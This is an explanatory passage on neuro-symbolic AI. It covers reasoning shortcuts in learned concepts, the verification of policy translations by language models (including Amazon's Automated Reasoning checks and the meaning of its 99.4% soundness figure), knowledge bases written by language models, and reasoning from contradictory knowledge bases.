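A reviewer who put the has-part rule into a knowledge base would be adding a false entry, and the check would not prevent that. The rule is useful for diagnosing the network's faults. An ordinary test might reveal that the network was wrong about wheels, while the rule shows that it is wrong about all parts of all things. Morris and Horrocks make the same case for extracting rules like "everything is a publication", which good test scores had hidden. Deleting the rule can't repair the network, because the network doesn't store it as a separate entry.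 Somebody has to retrain the network, or extract a complete set of rules, correct them, and run those instead. For monotonic networks a complete set exists in principle, but finding it means testing a huge number of candidates. On the Freebase benchmark there were 162,000 possible rules with one condition, and rules with two were too numerous to search. D'Avila Garcez calls extraction from large language models daunting, if not impossible.

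A reviewer can also start from a rule that ought to hold and check whether the network follows it, without extracting the network's other rules. Suppose a network without negative weights now warns about Ann's drugs. A pharmacist can write the rule that NSAIDs are unsafe for anyone on warfarin and check it with a few invented names. If the rule passes, the network will give the warning for every record that meets the rule's conditions, which no finite set of test patients could establish. If it fails, the pharmacist has a small example of a missed warning.

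The same guarantee is dangerous in a network that predicts which drugs are safe. Faithful rules show some of the drugs the network will approve, but only a complete set would show that it approves no others. If new facts can never withdraw a prediction, a network that approves ibuprofen for Ann's headache will still approve it after the hospital records that she takes warfarin. To avoid this, the network would have to require positive facts such as NoWarfarin(ann) before approving a drug, and the records software would have to remove that fact on the day she starts warfarin.

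## Logical symbols whose meaning is learned

Developers can write the rules themselves, instead of extracting them from a network, and use a network to determine from images or sensor data which basic facts hold. For example, a self-driving car might have the rule that it must stop for pedestrians and red lights. Nobody can type in whether a pedestrian is in front of the car as it drives, so a network determines from each camera image whether Pedestrian and RedLight are true, and an inference engine applies the rule to the results. Researchers call such systems neuro-symbolic and the basic facts concepts.

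Marking every pedestrian and traffic light in thousands of images is expensive, so developers usually train the network only on images and correct decisions. In DeepProbLog, one of the most studied of these systems, the network assigns each concept a probability, and the engine uses these to compute the probability of each decision. Suppose the network gives RedLight a probability of 0.9 and Pedestrian 0.2, and the system treats them as independent. The car may go only if both are false, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. If "stop" was correct, training adjusts the weights to raise this probability toward 1. Raising either concept's probability does this, even if only the other concept is present in the image.

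### Swapping pedestrians and red lights

A network can learn the wrong meaning for a symbol even if every rule is true and every training decision is correct. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls this a reasoning shortcut, defined as an assignment of concepts to images that fits the training decisions as well as possible but differs from the true one.

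In one driving example, the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network has learned to output RedLight for a pedestrian and Pedestrian for a red light. Another team then reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

| In the street | Network reports | Car's decision | Ambulance's decision in an emergency | Correct decision in an emergency |
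|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | go | go |
| red light only | Pedestrian | stop | stop | go |
| pedestrian only | RedLight | stop | go | stop |
| both | both | stop | stop | stop |

The car decides correctly in all four situations, so more training data of the same kind would not correct the network. In the third row, the ambulance drives at the pedestrian. Its rules are right and its reasoning engine is sound, but the network supplied a false fact. Wentworth's warning about labels fits this situation best, because nobody chose what RedLight would respond to. In a hand-written system, a misleading name can be traced to the person who chose it.

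Suppose a hospital uses a network that reads scanned notes and reports whether TakesWarfarin and HasUlcer are true for each patient, and the network learns only from whether pharmacists blocked ibuprofen. Either fact makes ibuprofen unsafe, so a network that swaps the two symbols still produces every correct ibuprofen warning. If the hospital later adds a rule that patients on warfarin need an extra INR test when they take paracetamol, the system with swapped symbols will order the test for patients with ulcers and omit it for patients who take warfarin but have no ulcer.

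Shortcuts also undermine the checks that make explicit rules attractive. A car that stopped for a pedestrian would give a red light as its reason. An engineer could prove that the car always stops when Pedestrian is true, but the proof would not show that the car stops for people. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in the overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, add that shortcuts do no harm if users only want accurate decisions in the conditions the network was trained for. Users who want only that, however, give up most of the reasons for using symbols.

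### Counting the assignments that fit

Researchers can count the shortcuts a task allows before they train a network. Let g be the true situation, α(g) the situation the network outputs, and β the function that applies the rules to a situation and returns a decision. An assignment α fits the rules and the labels if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every situation g in the training data. The intended assignment, α(g) = g, always fits, and any other assignment that fits is a shortcut.

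The driving example has four situations, and the network could report each as any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 assignments. Only "neither" leads to "go", so the network must report it correctly. The other three situations all lead to "stop", so the network can report each of them as any of the three. So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments fit the training data, and 26 of them are shortcuts. In general, m situations with the same decision multiply the count by mᵐ. If no training image shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the network can report that situation as any of the four, and the count rises to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36.

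The same calculation shows how much various remedies would help:

| Addition to training | Assignments that still fit |
|---|---|
| none | 27 |
| concept labels for images with only a pedestrian | 9 |
| reconstruction (the system must be able to redraw the image from the report, so different situations need different reports) | 6 |
| the ambulance's emergency decisions as a second task | 4 |
| separate detectors, one that sees only the traffic light and one that sees only the road | 1 |

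With the second task, a lone red light is the only situation that means "stop, but go in an emergency", so the network has to identify it correctly. It can still label "pedestrian only" and "both" as either of the two, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 assignments. Pedestrian is correct in all four. The network can be wrong about the red light only when a pedestrian is present, and neither vehicle's decisions depend on the light in that case.

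Real tasks allow far more shortcuts. BDD-OIA is a dataset of dashcam images with 21 concepts, such as "road clear" and "left lane", and four possible actions. The number of assignments that fit, by Marconato and colleagues' formula, has more than 900 digits. Many of these would be strange for a network to learn, and the count doesn't show how likely training is to reach any of them.

Software can count the assignments that fit when a task is too large to work out by hand. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) includes a tool for this in rsbench, a collection of tests for shortcuts. When the task is to determine whether an odd number of three bits are 1, the tool finds 24 assignments that fit if the training data cover every case, and 192 if there is only one example. It considers a narrower class of assignments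 than the calculation above. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) addresses the simpler question of whether exactly one assignment fits, and traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the one between pedestrians and red lights.

### When only the intended assignment fits

Shortcuts cannot arise if each decision follows from only one combination of concepts and the training data cover every combination. Few useful tasks are like that, because rules such as "stop for pedestrians and red lights" are meant to give the same answer in different situations.

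Otherwise, something else has to bring the count down to one. The count covers only assignments with a definite report for each situation, but a network can also hedge by giving two reports a probability of one half each. The overview presents a theorem that rules this out under three conditions:

- Each image determines which concepts are true.
- The concepts determine the decision.
- Mixing two reports that imply different decisions always makes the system less confident than the more confident of the two reports would alone.

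DeepProbLog's reasoning meets the third condition. If all three conditions hold and the count is one, any network that fits the decisions perfectly has learned the intended concepts.

A simpler test applies when the same network reads several objects separately, such as two handwritten digits that the system has to add. If the answer would always identify an object shown twice, the network can learn the concept from the decisions alone. Addition passes this test because each digit has a different double, so 6 can only come from 3 + 3. The question "are these two bits different?" fails because two 0s and two 1s give the same answer, and a network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still answer correctly every time. Passing the test also gives a guarantee for finite data, but with k objects per example, the bound on the number of examples grows at least as fast as 1/εᵏ, where ε is the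 concept error the user will accept.

The guarantee assumes that the objects in an example vary independently. MNIST-EvenOdd, a standard test, breaks this assumption by using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, none of which mixes even and odd digits. The even digits appear in the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. A network that reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 gets all four sums right while misreading every digit.

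### Decision accuracy and concept accuracy

Training won't necessarily find a shortcut that fits, but in experiments it often does. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system to add two handwritten digits, using all 100 pairs, and kept 30 nearly perfect networks of each kind. Between 83% and 100% of each kind had learned a shortcut. None learned one when the systems read each digit separately.

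The table gives F1 scores for DeepProbLog trained only on decisions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most of the true cases and reports few false ones. The first three rows come from Bortolotti and colleagues and the last from Marconato and colleagues.

| Test | Decisions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Kand-Logic (whether pictures of coloured shapes share a pattern) | 0.87 | 0.25 |
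| SDD-OIA (computer-generated traffic scenes) | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| BDD-OIA (real traffic scenes) | 0.71 | 0.39 |

Bortolotti and colleagues also tested the systems from SDD-OIA under an emergency rule like the ambulance's. DeepProbLog's decision score fell from 0.80 to 0.62. The score of an ordinary network without rules fell further, from 0.93 to 0.47, so poorly learned concepts don't make a neuro-symbolic system worse than the alternative. But users may expect more from the neuro-symbolic system because it appears to reason about pedestrians.

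### What the remedies achieve

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy for shortcuts. On BDD-OIA it raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.39 to 0.60, but the decision score fell from 0.71 to 0.68. A network trained on the concept labels alone also scored 0.60 on concepts, so shortcuts seem to explain roughly the gap between 0.39 and 0.60. The remaining errors probably come from difficult images and from poor labels, which Marconato and colleagues found for left turns.

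A few labels can be enough in theory but fail in practice. On MNIST-EvenOdd, labels for 4 and 9 rule out every assignment except the intended one. Once the network classifies 4 correctly, the sums determine 6 and 8, which determine 0 and 2. Yet in Marconato and colleagues' experiments, DeepProbLog with these labels had a concept score of 0.001. The theorem applies to networks that fit the decisions perfectly, but this one reached a decision score of only 0.85. Adding a term that encourages the network to use all ten digits raised the concept score to 0.88, and adding reconstruction as well raised it to 0.96. The same combination gave a concept score of only 0.47 in another of the three systems.

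Reconstruction alone did not help on this test. It stops a network from giving two different digits the same label, but not from swapping their labels. It is also hard to apply to street scenes, where the system would have to redraw a pedestrian against a cluttered background.

Adding a second training task worked much better. In one experiment, all three systems were trained only on the sums 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3, and their concept scores were about zero. A network can get these sums right while reading 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. That reading fails for products, because 0 × 2 becomes 1 × 1, which gives 1 instead of 0. Systems trained on both sums and products scored at least 0.98 on concepts. The difficulty is finding a second task that separates the concepts and collecting correct answers for it.

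*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes prototypes, which tie each concept to a few labelled examples. If the network represents images of the same concept similarly, one example per concept can in theory remove as many shortcuts as full labelling. In the overview's comparison of remedies, prototypes and concept labels both prevented all shortcuts on the arithmetic and logic tests, but neither prevented all of them on BDD-OIA.

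When shortcuts remain, a system can at least show which concepts are uncertain. A method called bears trains several networks on the same decisions while encouraging differences in the concepts they learn. If one network classifies pedestrians as red lights and another classifies red lights as pedestrians, their average is uncertain about both, but it stays certain about green lights, which all the networks classify the same way. This doesn't make the concepts more accurate, but it shows people which ones to distrust and which to label first. An approve-if-proved rule could also keep the ambulance still whenever Pedestrian is uncertain.

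A single network often can't express this doubt, because many systems give each concept an independent probability. If the data show that there is either a pedestrian or a red light, but not which, such a network would have to give each a probability of 50%. That implies a 25% chance that neither is present and the answer is "go". The network therefore scores better in training by giving one of them a probability of 100%, even if it is the wrong one. NeSyDM, a newer method, avoids this by using a single network that can represent how concepts depend on each other, and it matched or outperformed bears.

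None of these remedies works everywhere. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (September 2026) still described standard training as unable to escape a shortcut, since a network that has learned one already has the best possible training score. Changing the type of neuro-symbolic system rarely helps either. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) explains that shortcuts can affect any system whose training score doesn't depend on the quality of its concepts.

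### Learned rules and pre-trained networks

The problem gets worse if the system learns its rules as well. Suppose it must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data never pair an even first digit with an odd second one. It can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and learn the rule "subtract the second from the first". This gives the right answer for every training pair (1 if the sum is odd, 0 if it is even), but −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti et al., 2025) reports experiments in which even combinations of remedies often failed to make systems learn both the right concepts and the right rules.

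Developers can also start from a network already trained on huge numbers of captioned images. According to the overview, this should help, because matching pictures to captions forces a network to distinguish many everyday things. In the emergency test, the accuracy of a system built on one such network, CLIP, fell the least, from 0.90 to 0.81. But the overview also cites evidence that pre-trained networks can miss basic visual concepts, and nobody has worked out how the theory of shortcuts applies to them.

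Checking for a shortcut takes far fewer labels than preventing one. A developer can label the concepts in a sample of images and compare the labels with the network's predictions. A network that swaps pedestrians and red lights would fail on the first image that shows only one of them, but detecting a confusion that affects only rare scenes would take a much larger sample.

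## Knowledge bases written by language models

In the driving examples, people wrote the rules and a network supplied the facts. Writing rules by hand is slow; Cyc took 2,000 person-years. But most organisations already have their rules in ordinary prose, such as refund policies or clinical guidelines, and a language model can translate that prose into logic. The engine that reasons from the translation can be as sound as any other, but it cannot check whether the translation preserves the document's meaning.

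Researchers call this kind of translation autoformalization. Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues surveyed 81 papers in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* and found that few define the task precisely. Their definition requires an equivalence criterion, which specifies when a formula and a sentence mean the same thing for the purpose at hand. Researchers usually can't compute whether a translation meets this criterion, so they substitute a validation criterion, such as whether a solver gets the known right answer from the formulas. A bad translation can pass such a test, especially if the question has only two possible answers. Mensfelt and colleagues conclude that fully automatic, formal verification of a translation appears impossible even in principle, because the meaning of ordinary language is not formal.

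### From a policy document to rules

Automated Reasoning checks is a commercial service from Amazon Web Services that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. The main account of it is by An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a later version of a paper that Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) released under the same title. Their running example is the admission policy of an imaginary park:

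- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get 40% off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of their final admission with credits. A credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and the park sells them in fives. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

The service first splits the document into passages, because language models make more mistakes with long texts. For each passage, a language model picks out the statements that logic can express and translates them into variables and rules. Each variable has a type and a description in English. The rules are in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. The low-season price becomes `(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`, which means that the admission fee in low season is 0.75 times the base fee. If the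 model writes something malformed, the service sends the error back to the model for repair.

The service then has to combine the passages, which may use different names for the same quantity or the same name for different quantities. The program uses a numerical measure of similarity in meaning to group variables with similar descriptions, and merges each group into one variable. It renames variables that share a name but fall into different groups. A wrong merge can make a rule useless. Suppose a hospital's guideline mentions a patient's daily dose and the maximum daily dose, and the program merges the two. The rule that the dose must not exceed the maximum then compares a number with itself, so it is satisfied whatever the dose.

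Next, people can vet the rules. A checking program warns them about unused variables and contradictory rules. They can read each rule in SMT-LIB or in structured English, generated from fixed templates so that no language model can introduce new errors. They can also write test questions or have a solver generate scenarios from the rules. If a reviewer disagrees with the result of a generated scenario, the fault must be in the rules, because no question had to be translated.

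### Checking an answer

Suppose a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no. A language model translates the exchange into premises (a senior, the low season, $35.40) and a conclusion (entry is not allowed). The service has three language models do this separately and uses a solver to compare the results, so translations that look different but are logically equivalent still count as agreeing. By default, all three must agree. The solver then compares the premises and conclusion with the policy, and the service returns one of seven findings:

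| Finding | When the service returns it |
|---|---|
| TooComplex | the text or its translation is too long |
| TranslationAmbiguous | too few translations agree |
| NoTranslations | the policy's variables cannot express the text |
| Impossible | the premises contradict the policy |
| Invalid | the policy and premises entail that the conclusion is false |
| Valid | the policy and premises entail the conclusion |
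| Satisfiable | the policy and premises entail neither |

Only "Valid" counts as approval, so this is an approve-if-proved rule. The service checks for "Impossible" before "Valid" because contradictory premises entail everything, so any answer would otherwise pass. If a policy contradicts itself, the service therefore returns "Impossible" for every question it can translate, instead of approving every answer.

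The chatbot's answer about the park is only "Satisfiable". Without credits, the senior pays $37.50 less 40%, which is $22.50, plus the $10 fee. Tax brings the total to $35.75, which is 35 cents over budget. With credits, the discount falls to 25% and the total before tax rises to $38.125. But the senior can cover $15 of that with credits that cost $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash, for a total of $32.125, or $35.34 with tax, which is within the budget. When An and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to judge the chatbot's answer directly, both accepted it on the assumption that the smaller discount made credits pointless.

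The solver's verdict depends on how the rules encode "final expense". They apply the tax to what the visitor spends. Only the park can say whether it meant to tax the admission fee of $38.125 instead. If it did, the total with credits would be $35.94, and the chatbot's "no" would be correct.

### What 99.4% soundness means here

An and colleagues report that the service exceeds 99% soundness, which they define as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. We can call this measured soundness to distinguish it from the logical property. It describes how the whole system, including the translation, performed on a particular test.

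They tested the service on questions about policy documents whose answers are correct only under stated conditions. The test set had 377 correct answers and 186 that the service should not approve, most of which they made by altering correct answers, for instance by removing a condition or negating the claim. Nobody vetted the machine-written rules. They ran each example three times, for 1,689 decisions. The service made 10 wrong approvals, so its measured soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%.

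It approved only 179 answers, so 5.6% of its approvals were wrong. It approved 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, a recall of 14.9%. A system that never approved anything would have a measured soundness of 100%.

| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Measured soundness | Share of approvals that are wrong | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% | 14.9% |
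| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% | 6.6% |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% | 32.4% |
| One language-model judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% | 55.0% |

LINC is an earlier research system that translates the policy and the question together into first-order logic. It samples several translations from one language model, runs a theorem prover on each, and takes the majority verdict. It was the only other method above 99%, but it could not produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 decisions. The judges are language models that read the policy and the answer and give a verdict without using formal logic.

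Someone who receives an approved answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. Of the answers Amazon's service approved, 5.6% were wrong, compared with 7.3% for the single judge with extended thinking, which approved more than three times as many correct answers. The difference in error rates could easily be chance, since the service made only 10 wrong approvals. Each example ran three times, so those 10 could have come from as few as four examples.

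An and colleagues chose their measure because their customers, who run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely any given request is to be wrongly approved. If the service withholds approval, the chatbot can revise its answer or a human agent can take over, so An and colleagues regard low recall as a source of extra work rather than a danger. They acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and report recall alongside it.

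That is a reasonable choice for the operator, but the soundness figure also depends on the share of the chatbot's answers that are wrong. If 1% were wrong, a system that approved everything would reach 99% soundness. If 90% were wrong and the service made errors at the same rates as in the test, its measured soundness would still be 98.4%, but about half of its approvals would be wrong.

The service looks better when a chatbot revises its answers using the service's findings. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of "Valid" answers from 9% to 46%. The service itself made those judgments, so some of the gain could come from wrong answers that it eventually approved. But the benchmark also had 14 questions that could not be answered from the documents. After up to ten rounds of revision, the service had approved an answer to one of these, a panel of three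 judges that had to agree had approved answers to nine, and a single judge had approved answers to all 14.

### Vetting an airline's refund policy

An and colleagues studied the effect of human vetting on rules for Ryanair's refund policy, using 62 test cases, 44 of which had correct answers. With unvetted rules, the service approved 11 correct answers and two wrong ones. After several person-hours of vetting, it approved 20 correct answers and no wrong ones. Measured soundness rose from 96.8% to 100%, and recall from 25% to 45.5%.

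The sample is too small to support a claim of perfection. By the rule of three, no wrong approvals in 62 decisions is compatible with a true wrong-approval rate of almost 5%. Also, only about a third of the tests were held out while the reviewers revised the rules, so the rest could have influenced the revisions.

One error in the language model's translation was an instance of the qualification problem. The policy first denies a refund to anyone who didn't take a flight that operated, then later lists exceptions, such as for passengers the airline refused to board. The model translated the first statement without its exceptions. When a test question mentioned a passenger denied boarding, the service returned "Impossible" and listed the two conflicting rules, so the reviewers could see what to correct.

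Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but does not make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim one. The reviewers had to choose an interpretation because a language model could only have guessed.

A hospital or insurer may have far more text. The service produced 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables from a 274-page document. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each rule would need about 49 hours to read them all once, and more than a million pairs of rules might interact. An and colleagues say that vetting takes significant effort upfront, though a company can reuse the vetted rules for every later answer.

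Reviewers with limited time should probably look for missing exceptions before missing rules, because a missing rule usually only prevents some approvals. According to An and colleagues, numerical tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are also hard to translate without human help. They add that their altered test answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make.

### When agreement is evidence

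Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 of the 317 correct ones. Language models learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, in which case a second and third translation add little evidence. If each translator instead misread 5% of answers independently, all three would misread the same answer only about once in 8,000 cases. Requiring agreement also doesn't catch errors in the policy rules, because all three translations use the same rules. Shared misreadings or errors in the rules could explain the ten wrong approvals that remained.

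Agreement between translations is better evidence that they are correct when the translators have different tasks. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling have a language model translate a general rule into a logical formula, and separately write one concrete example that the rule allows and one that it forbids. A solver then checks the formula against both examples. In one puzzle, Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A language model might wrongly translate this as "there is *some* type of machine that they don't both repair". The forbidden example, in which both repair televisions, is consistent with that formula, so the check fails and reveals the mistake.

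With GPT-4, about 1,000 of 1,834 puzzles passed this check, and all of their answers were right after Raza and Milic-Frayling corrected errors in the answer keys. Only 21.7% of the hardest puzzles, which came from law-school admission tests, passed. The older GPT-3.5 made a few mistakes that the check missed. In one, it translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the rule and the example. In another, it merged "nice" and "kind" into a single property, much as Amazon's service might merge two variables.

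Another common check translates the formula back into English and compares the result with the original sentence. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) warn that the return translation can preserve a systematic error from the first one. They use a hand-built grammar of English instead of a second language model. The grammar produces the possible readings of a sentence, and a solver checks whether the formula is equivalent to one of them. If the grammar can't handle the sentence or the search is incomplete, the program abstains. When Clark and Katz used it to filter translations for reasoning problems, every answer it let through was correct. The program's feedback on what was wrong also raised a language model's repair rate for faulty translations from 4.8% to 22.8%, and showing the model the closest reading from the grammar raised the rate to 62.6%.

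A grammar-based check is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model, but it can't determine which reading the writer intended. Clark and Katz cite audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. Suppose a guideline warns against ibuprofen for "patients who take warfarin or apixaban and have an ulcer". The warning may cover only patients with an ulcer, or it may cover everyone on warfarin plus those on apixaban who have an ulcer. Both readings are grammatical, so the check could accept a formula for either one. Under the first, a patient on warfarin without an ulcer would get no warning.

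*Position* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with solvers, is more optimistic. It argues that a system keeps its soundness guarantee as long as a sound solver or proof checker makes the final decision, whereas with a learned judge soundness is only probabilistic. This is right about the derivation, but the solver certifies only that one formula follows from others. It does not certify that the formulas match the English that the doctor or customer reads.

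### Language models that supply premises or facts

A language model can also add premises that no document contains. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) checks the written reasoning that a language model gives for an answer. It translates each step into logic, and a solver determines whether the step follows from what is already established. If it doesn't, a language model looks for a premise that would make it follow, drawing on the question, the source document or common sense.

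In an example from Feng and colleagues, Charlie was born in 2005, lives with his parent, and wants to know whether he qualifies in 2023 for a benefit for people under 21. The step "Charlie is at most 18" doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so the program adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. A step giving his age as "at most 15" would lack support but wouldn't contradict this premise, since a 14-year-old satisfies both limits. Feng and colleagues write that it would be a contradiction. The program distinguishes these two failures, which even experts can confuse.

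A list of premises helps a reviewer, but a program that can add its own premises can prove a great deal. Feng and colleagues therefore have another language model judge the premises. In a test on tax law, that model judged 83.9% of the common-sense premises acceptable. On puzzles with explicit rules, 94.1% of the answers whose reasoning passed the check were correct, compared with 75.8% of all answers. On biomedical questions, the figures were 84.3% and 81.4%, so answers that passed were only slightly more likely to be correct than answers overall. Feng and colleagues state that their method cannot guarantee that the premises or the original reasoning are correct.

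In a more cautious approach, experts write the rules, the language model only extracts facts from text, and an inference engine draws the conclusion. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, tested this with 11 language models on three tasks, including judging statements about who may join a clinical trial. The average F1 score was 79.8%, compared with 75.2% when the models answered directly after seeing a few examples. The score fell to 70.1% when the models extracted the facts and drew the conclusion themselves, so the inference engine helped.

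Even so, 20.6% of the positive conclusions were wrong, compared with 14.7% for direct answers. The F1 score rose because the system found more of the true cases, a trade-off that suits screening better than approval. The engine can't correct the language model's extraction errors. In the clinical-trial task, one of the "facts" was whether the statement followed from the trial's criteria, so the language model still had to do much of the reasoning.

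### Millions of facts from one language model

In *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), Hu, Nguyen and colleagues built an entire knowledge base from what GPT-4.1 had learned in training. They asked the model for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then about everything named in its answers, and so on. This took 18 days, cost about $14,000 and produced 100 million triples, which are simple statements consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. In an automated comparison of 1,000 triples with web pages, 75.5% were true and 19.5% false. People who checked 100 triples found 75% true and 14% false. Many marriages were recorded for only one spouse, so a query about the other could fail. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) reports that web search results confirmed only 31% of the triples in the project's first version, though another 61% were plausible.

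Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, used GPT-5.1 and a new method to build a much more accurate version with 38.4 million triples. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) reports that of 200 triples checked by hand, 94.5% were true and 2.0% false. An automated check of 1,000 found 92.8% true and 0.5% false. Those rates imply between 190,000 and 770,000 false triples in the whole collection. At the higher rate, about one in five conclusions drawn from twelve randomly chosen triples would depend on at least one false triple. The samples cover general knowledge, so they don't show how accurate the entries are on a particular subject such as drug interactions.

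Earlier versions of the method identified things by name alone, so they could confuse the city of Munich with the film *Munich*. The new version gives each thing a number and a short description, and uses a language model to check whether a newly mentioned name refers to something already in the collection. In samples of 100, 98% of these matches were right when the names were the same, and 91% when they differed. A wrong match can do more harm than a single false triple, because facts about one thing become attached to another. If a medical knowledge base treated two drugs as one, a rule about either would apply to both.

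The descriptions also help people and programs check the entries. When the automated judge evaluated the same triples without descriptions, the share it rated true fell to 80%, because the triples alone did not identify which Munich an entry was about.

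## Reasoning with contradictory knowledge

Some of the false entries in a large machine-written knowledge base will contradict true ones. In classical logic a single contradiction entails every sentence, so a sound and complete engine could prove any drug both safe and dangerous. The two main ways to prevent this are to reason only from consistent parts of the knowledge base or to use a logic in which a contradiction doesn't entail every sentence.

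### Three lines to any conclusion

Suppose one source lists ibuprofen as unsafe for Ann and another lists it as safe for her. The knowledge base then contains both Unsafe(ibuprofen, ann) and ¬Unsafe(ibuprofen, ann), and an engine can prove that paracetamol is safe for her:

1. Unsafe(ibuprofen, ann), a stored entry
2. Unsafe(ibuprofen, ann) ∨ ¬Unsafe(paracetamol, ann), from 1, because an "or" sentence is true if its first half is true
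3. ¬Unsafe(paracetamol, ann), from 2 and the stored entry ¬Unsafe(ibuprofen, ann)

If the second half of line 2 is Unsafe(paracetamol, ann) instead, the same steps prove that paracetamol is unsafe for Ann. Logicians call this result "explosion". William of Soissons discovered the argument in the twelfth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996).

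The definition of entailment gives the same result. No interpretation makes both entries about ibuprofen true, so none makes the whole knowledge base true and the conclusion false. A resolution engine can derive the empty clause from those two entries alone, so it can answer "yes" to every query and, under an approve-if-proved rule, would approve every drug for every patient.

The encyclopedia lists data-entry mistakes and the use of several sources as common causes of contradictions. For example, if a hospital merged the interaction lists from MediQ and Stockley's and added the rule that no interaction is both mild and severe, each of the 110 interactions that MediQ grades as mild and Stockley's as severe would create a contradiction. Some contradictions have innocent causes. *Queries With Exact Truth Values in Paraconsistent Description Logics* (Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Kozhemiachenko, 2024)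 describes a university whose records list a woman both as an associate professor and as head of a department chair, a post that only full professors can hold, perhaps because her promotion isn't final yet. In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement, so those records entail even that she is a course.

Designers can search a knowledge base for contradictions and remove them. But in first-order logic the search may never end if there is no contradiction, so they can't always confirm that the knowledge base is consistent. When they do find a contradiction, someone has to work out which entry is wrong.

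### Reasoning from repairs

A repair is a consistent part of the knowledge base that leaves out as little as possible. In the usual version it keeps all the rules and drops only facts, and putting back any dropped fact would create a contradiction. Suppose the knowledge base contains three facts:

- NSAID(ibuprofen)
- TakesWarfarin(ann), from the hospital's records
- TakesApixaban(ann), from her family doctor's records

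One rule states that nobody takes both blood thinners. Two more state that NSAIDs are unsafe for anyone on warfarin and for anyone on apixaban. The last states that anyone on warfarin needs INR tests. There are two repairs, one without the apixaban fact and one without the warfarin fact. An engine can accept what follows from every repair, from the facts that all repairs share (their intersection), or from at least one repair:

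| Conclusion | Every repair | Intersection | At least one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen is an NSAID | yes | yes | yes |
| Ibuprofen is unsafe for Ann | yes | no | yes |
| Ann needs INR tests | no | no | yes |

The warning about ibuprofen follows from each repair for a different reason. It doesn't follow from the intersection, which contains neither blood thinner. *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (2020) points out that the three standards always have the same order of strictness. Whatever follows from the intersection follows from every repair, and whatever follows from every repair follows from at least one.

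The strictest standard suits clearances because it withholds approval when the evidence is in dispute, but it can be unsafe for warnings. If a system blocks a drug only when it can prove a danger, Ann gets no warning about ibuprofen under this standard, although both records imply one. A cautious designer could require clearances to follow from the intersection of the repairs, and warnings to follow from at least one repair.

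The choice also depends on how much computation is needed. Twenty separate conflicts like the one about Ann's blood thinner produce 2²⁰ repairs, more than a million. Checking whether a fact follows from every repair is coNP-complete even in three small description logics, according to *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026). The intersection is often easier to use, and *Consistent Query Answering for Existential Rules with Closed Predicates* (2024) describes it as a sound approximation of the every-repair standard. *Exploiting Uncertainty for Querying Inconsistent Description Logics Knowledge Bases* (2023) shows how an engine can apply the intersection without listing the repairs. The engine finds every justification for the contradiction, marks the facts in them as contested, and accepts a conclusion if it has a justification without contested facts.

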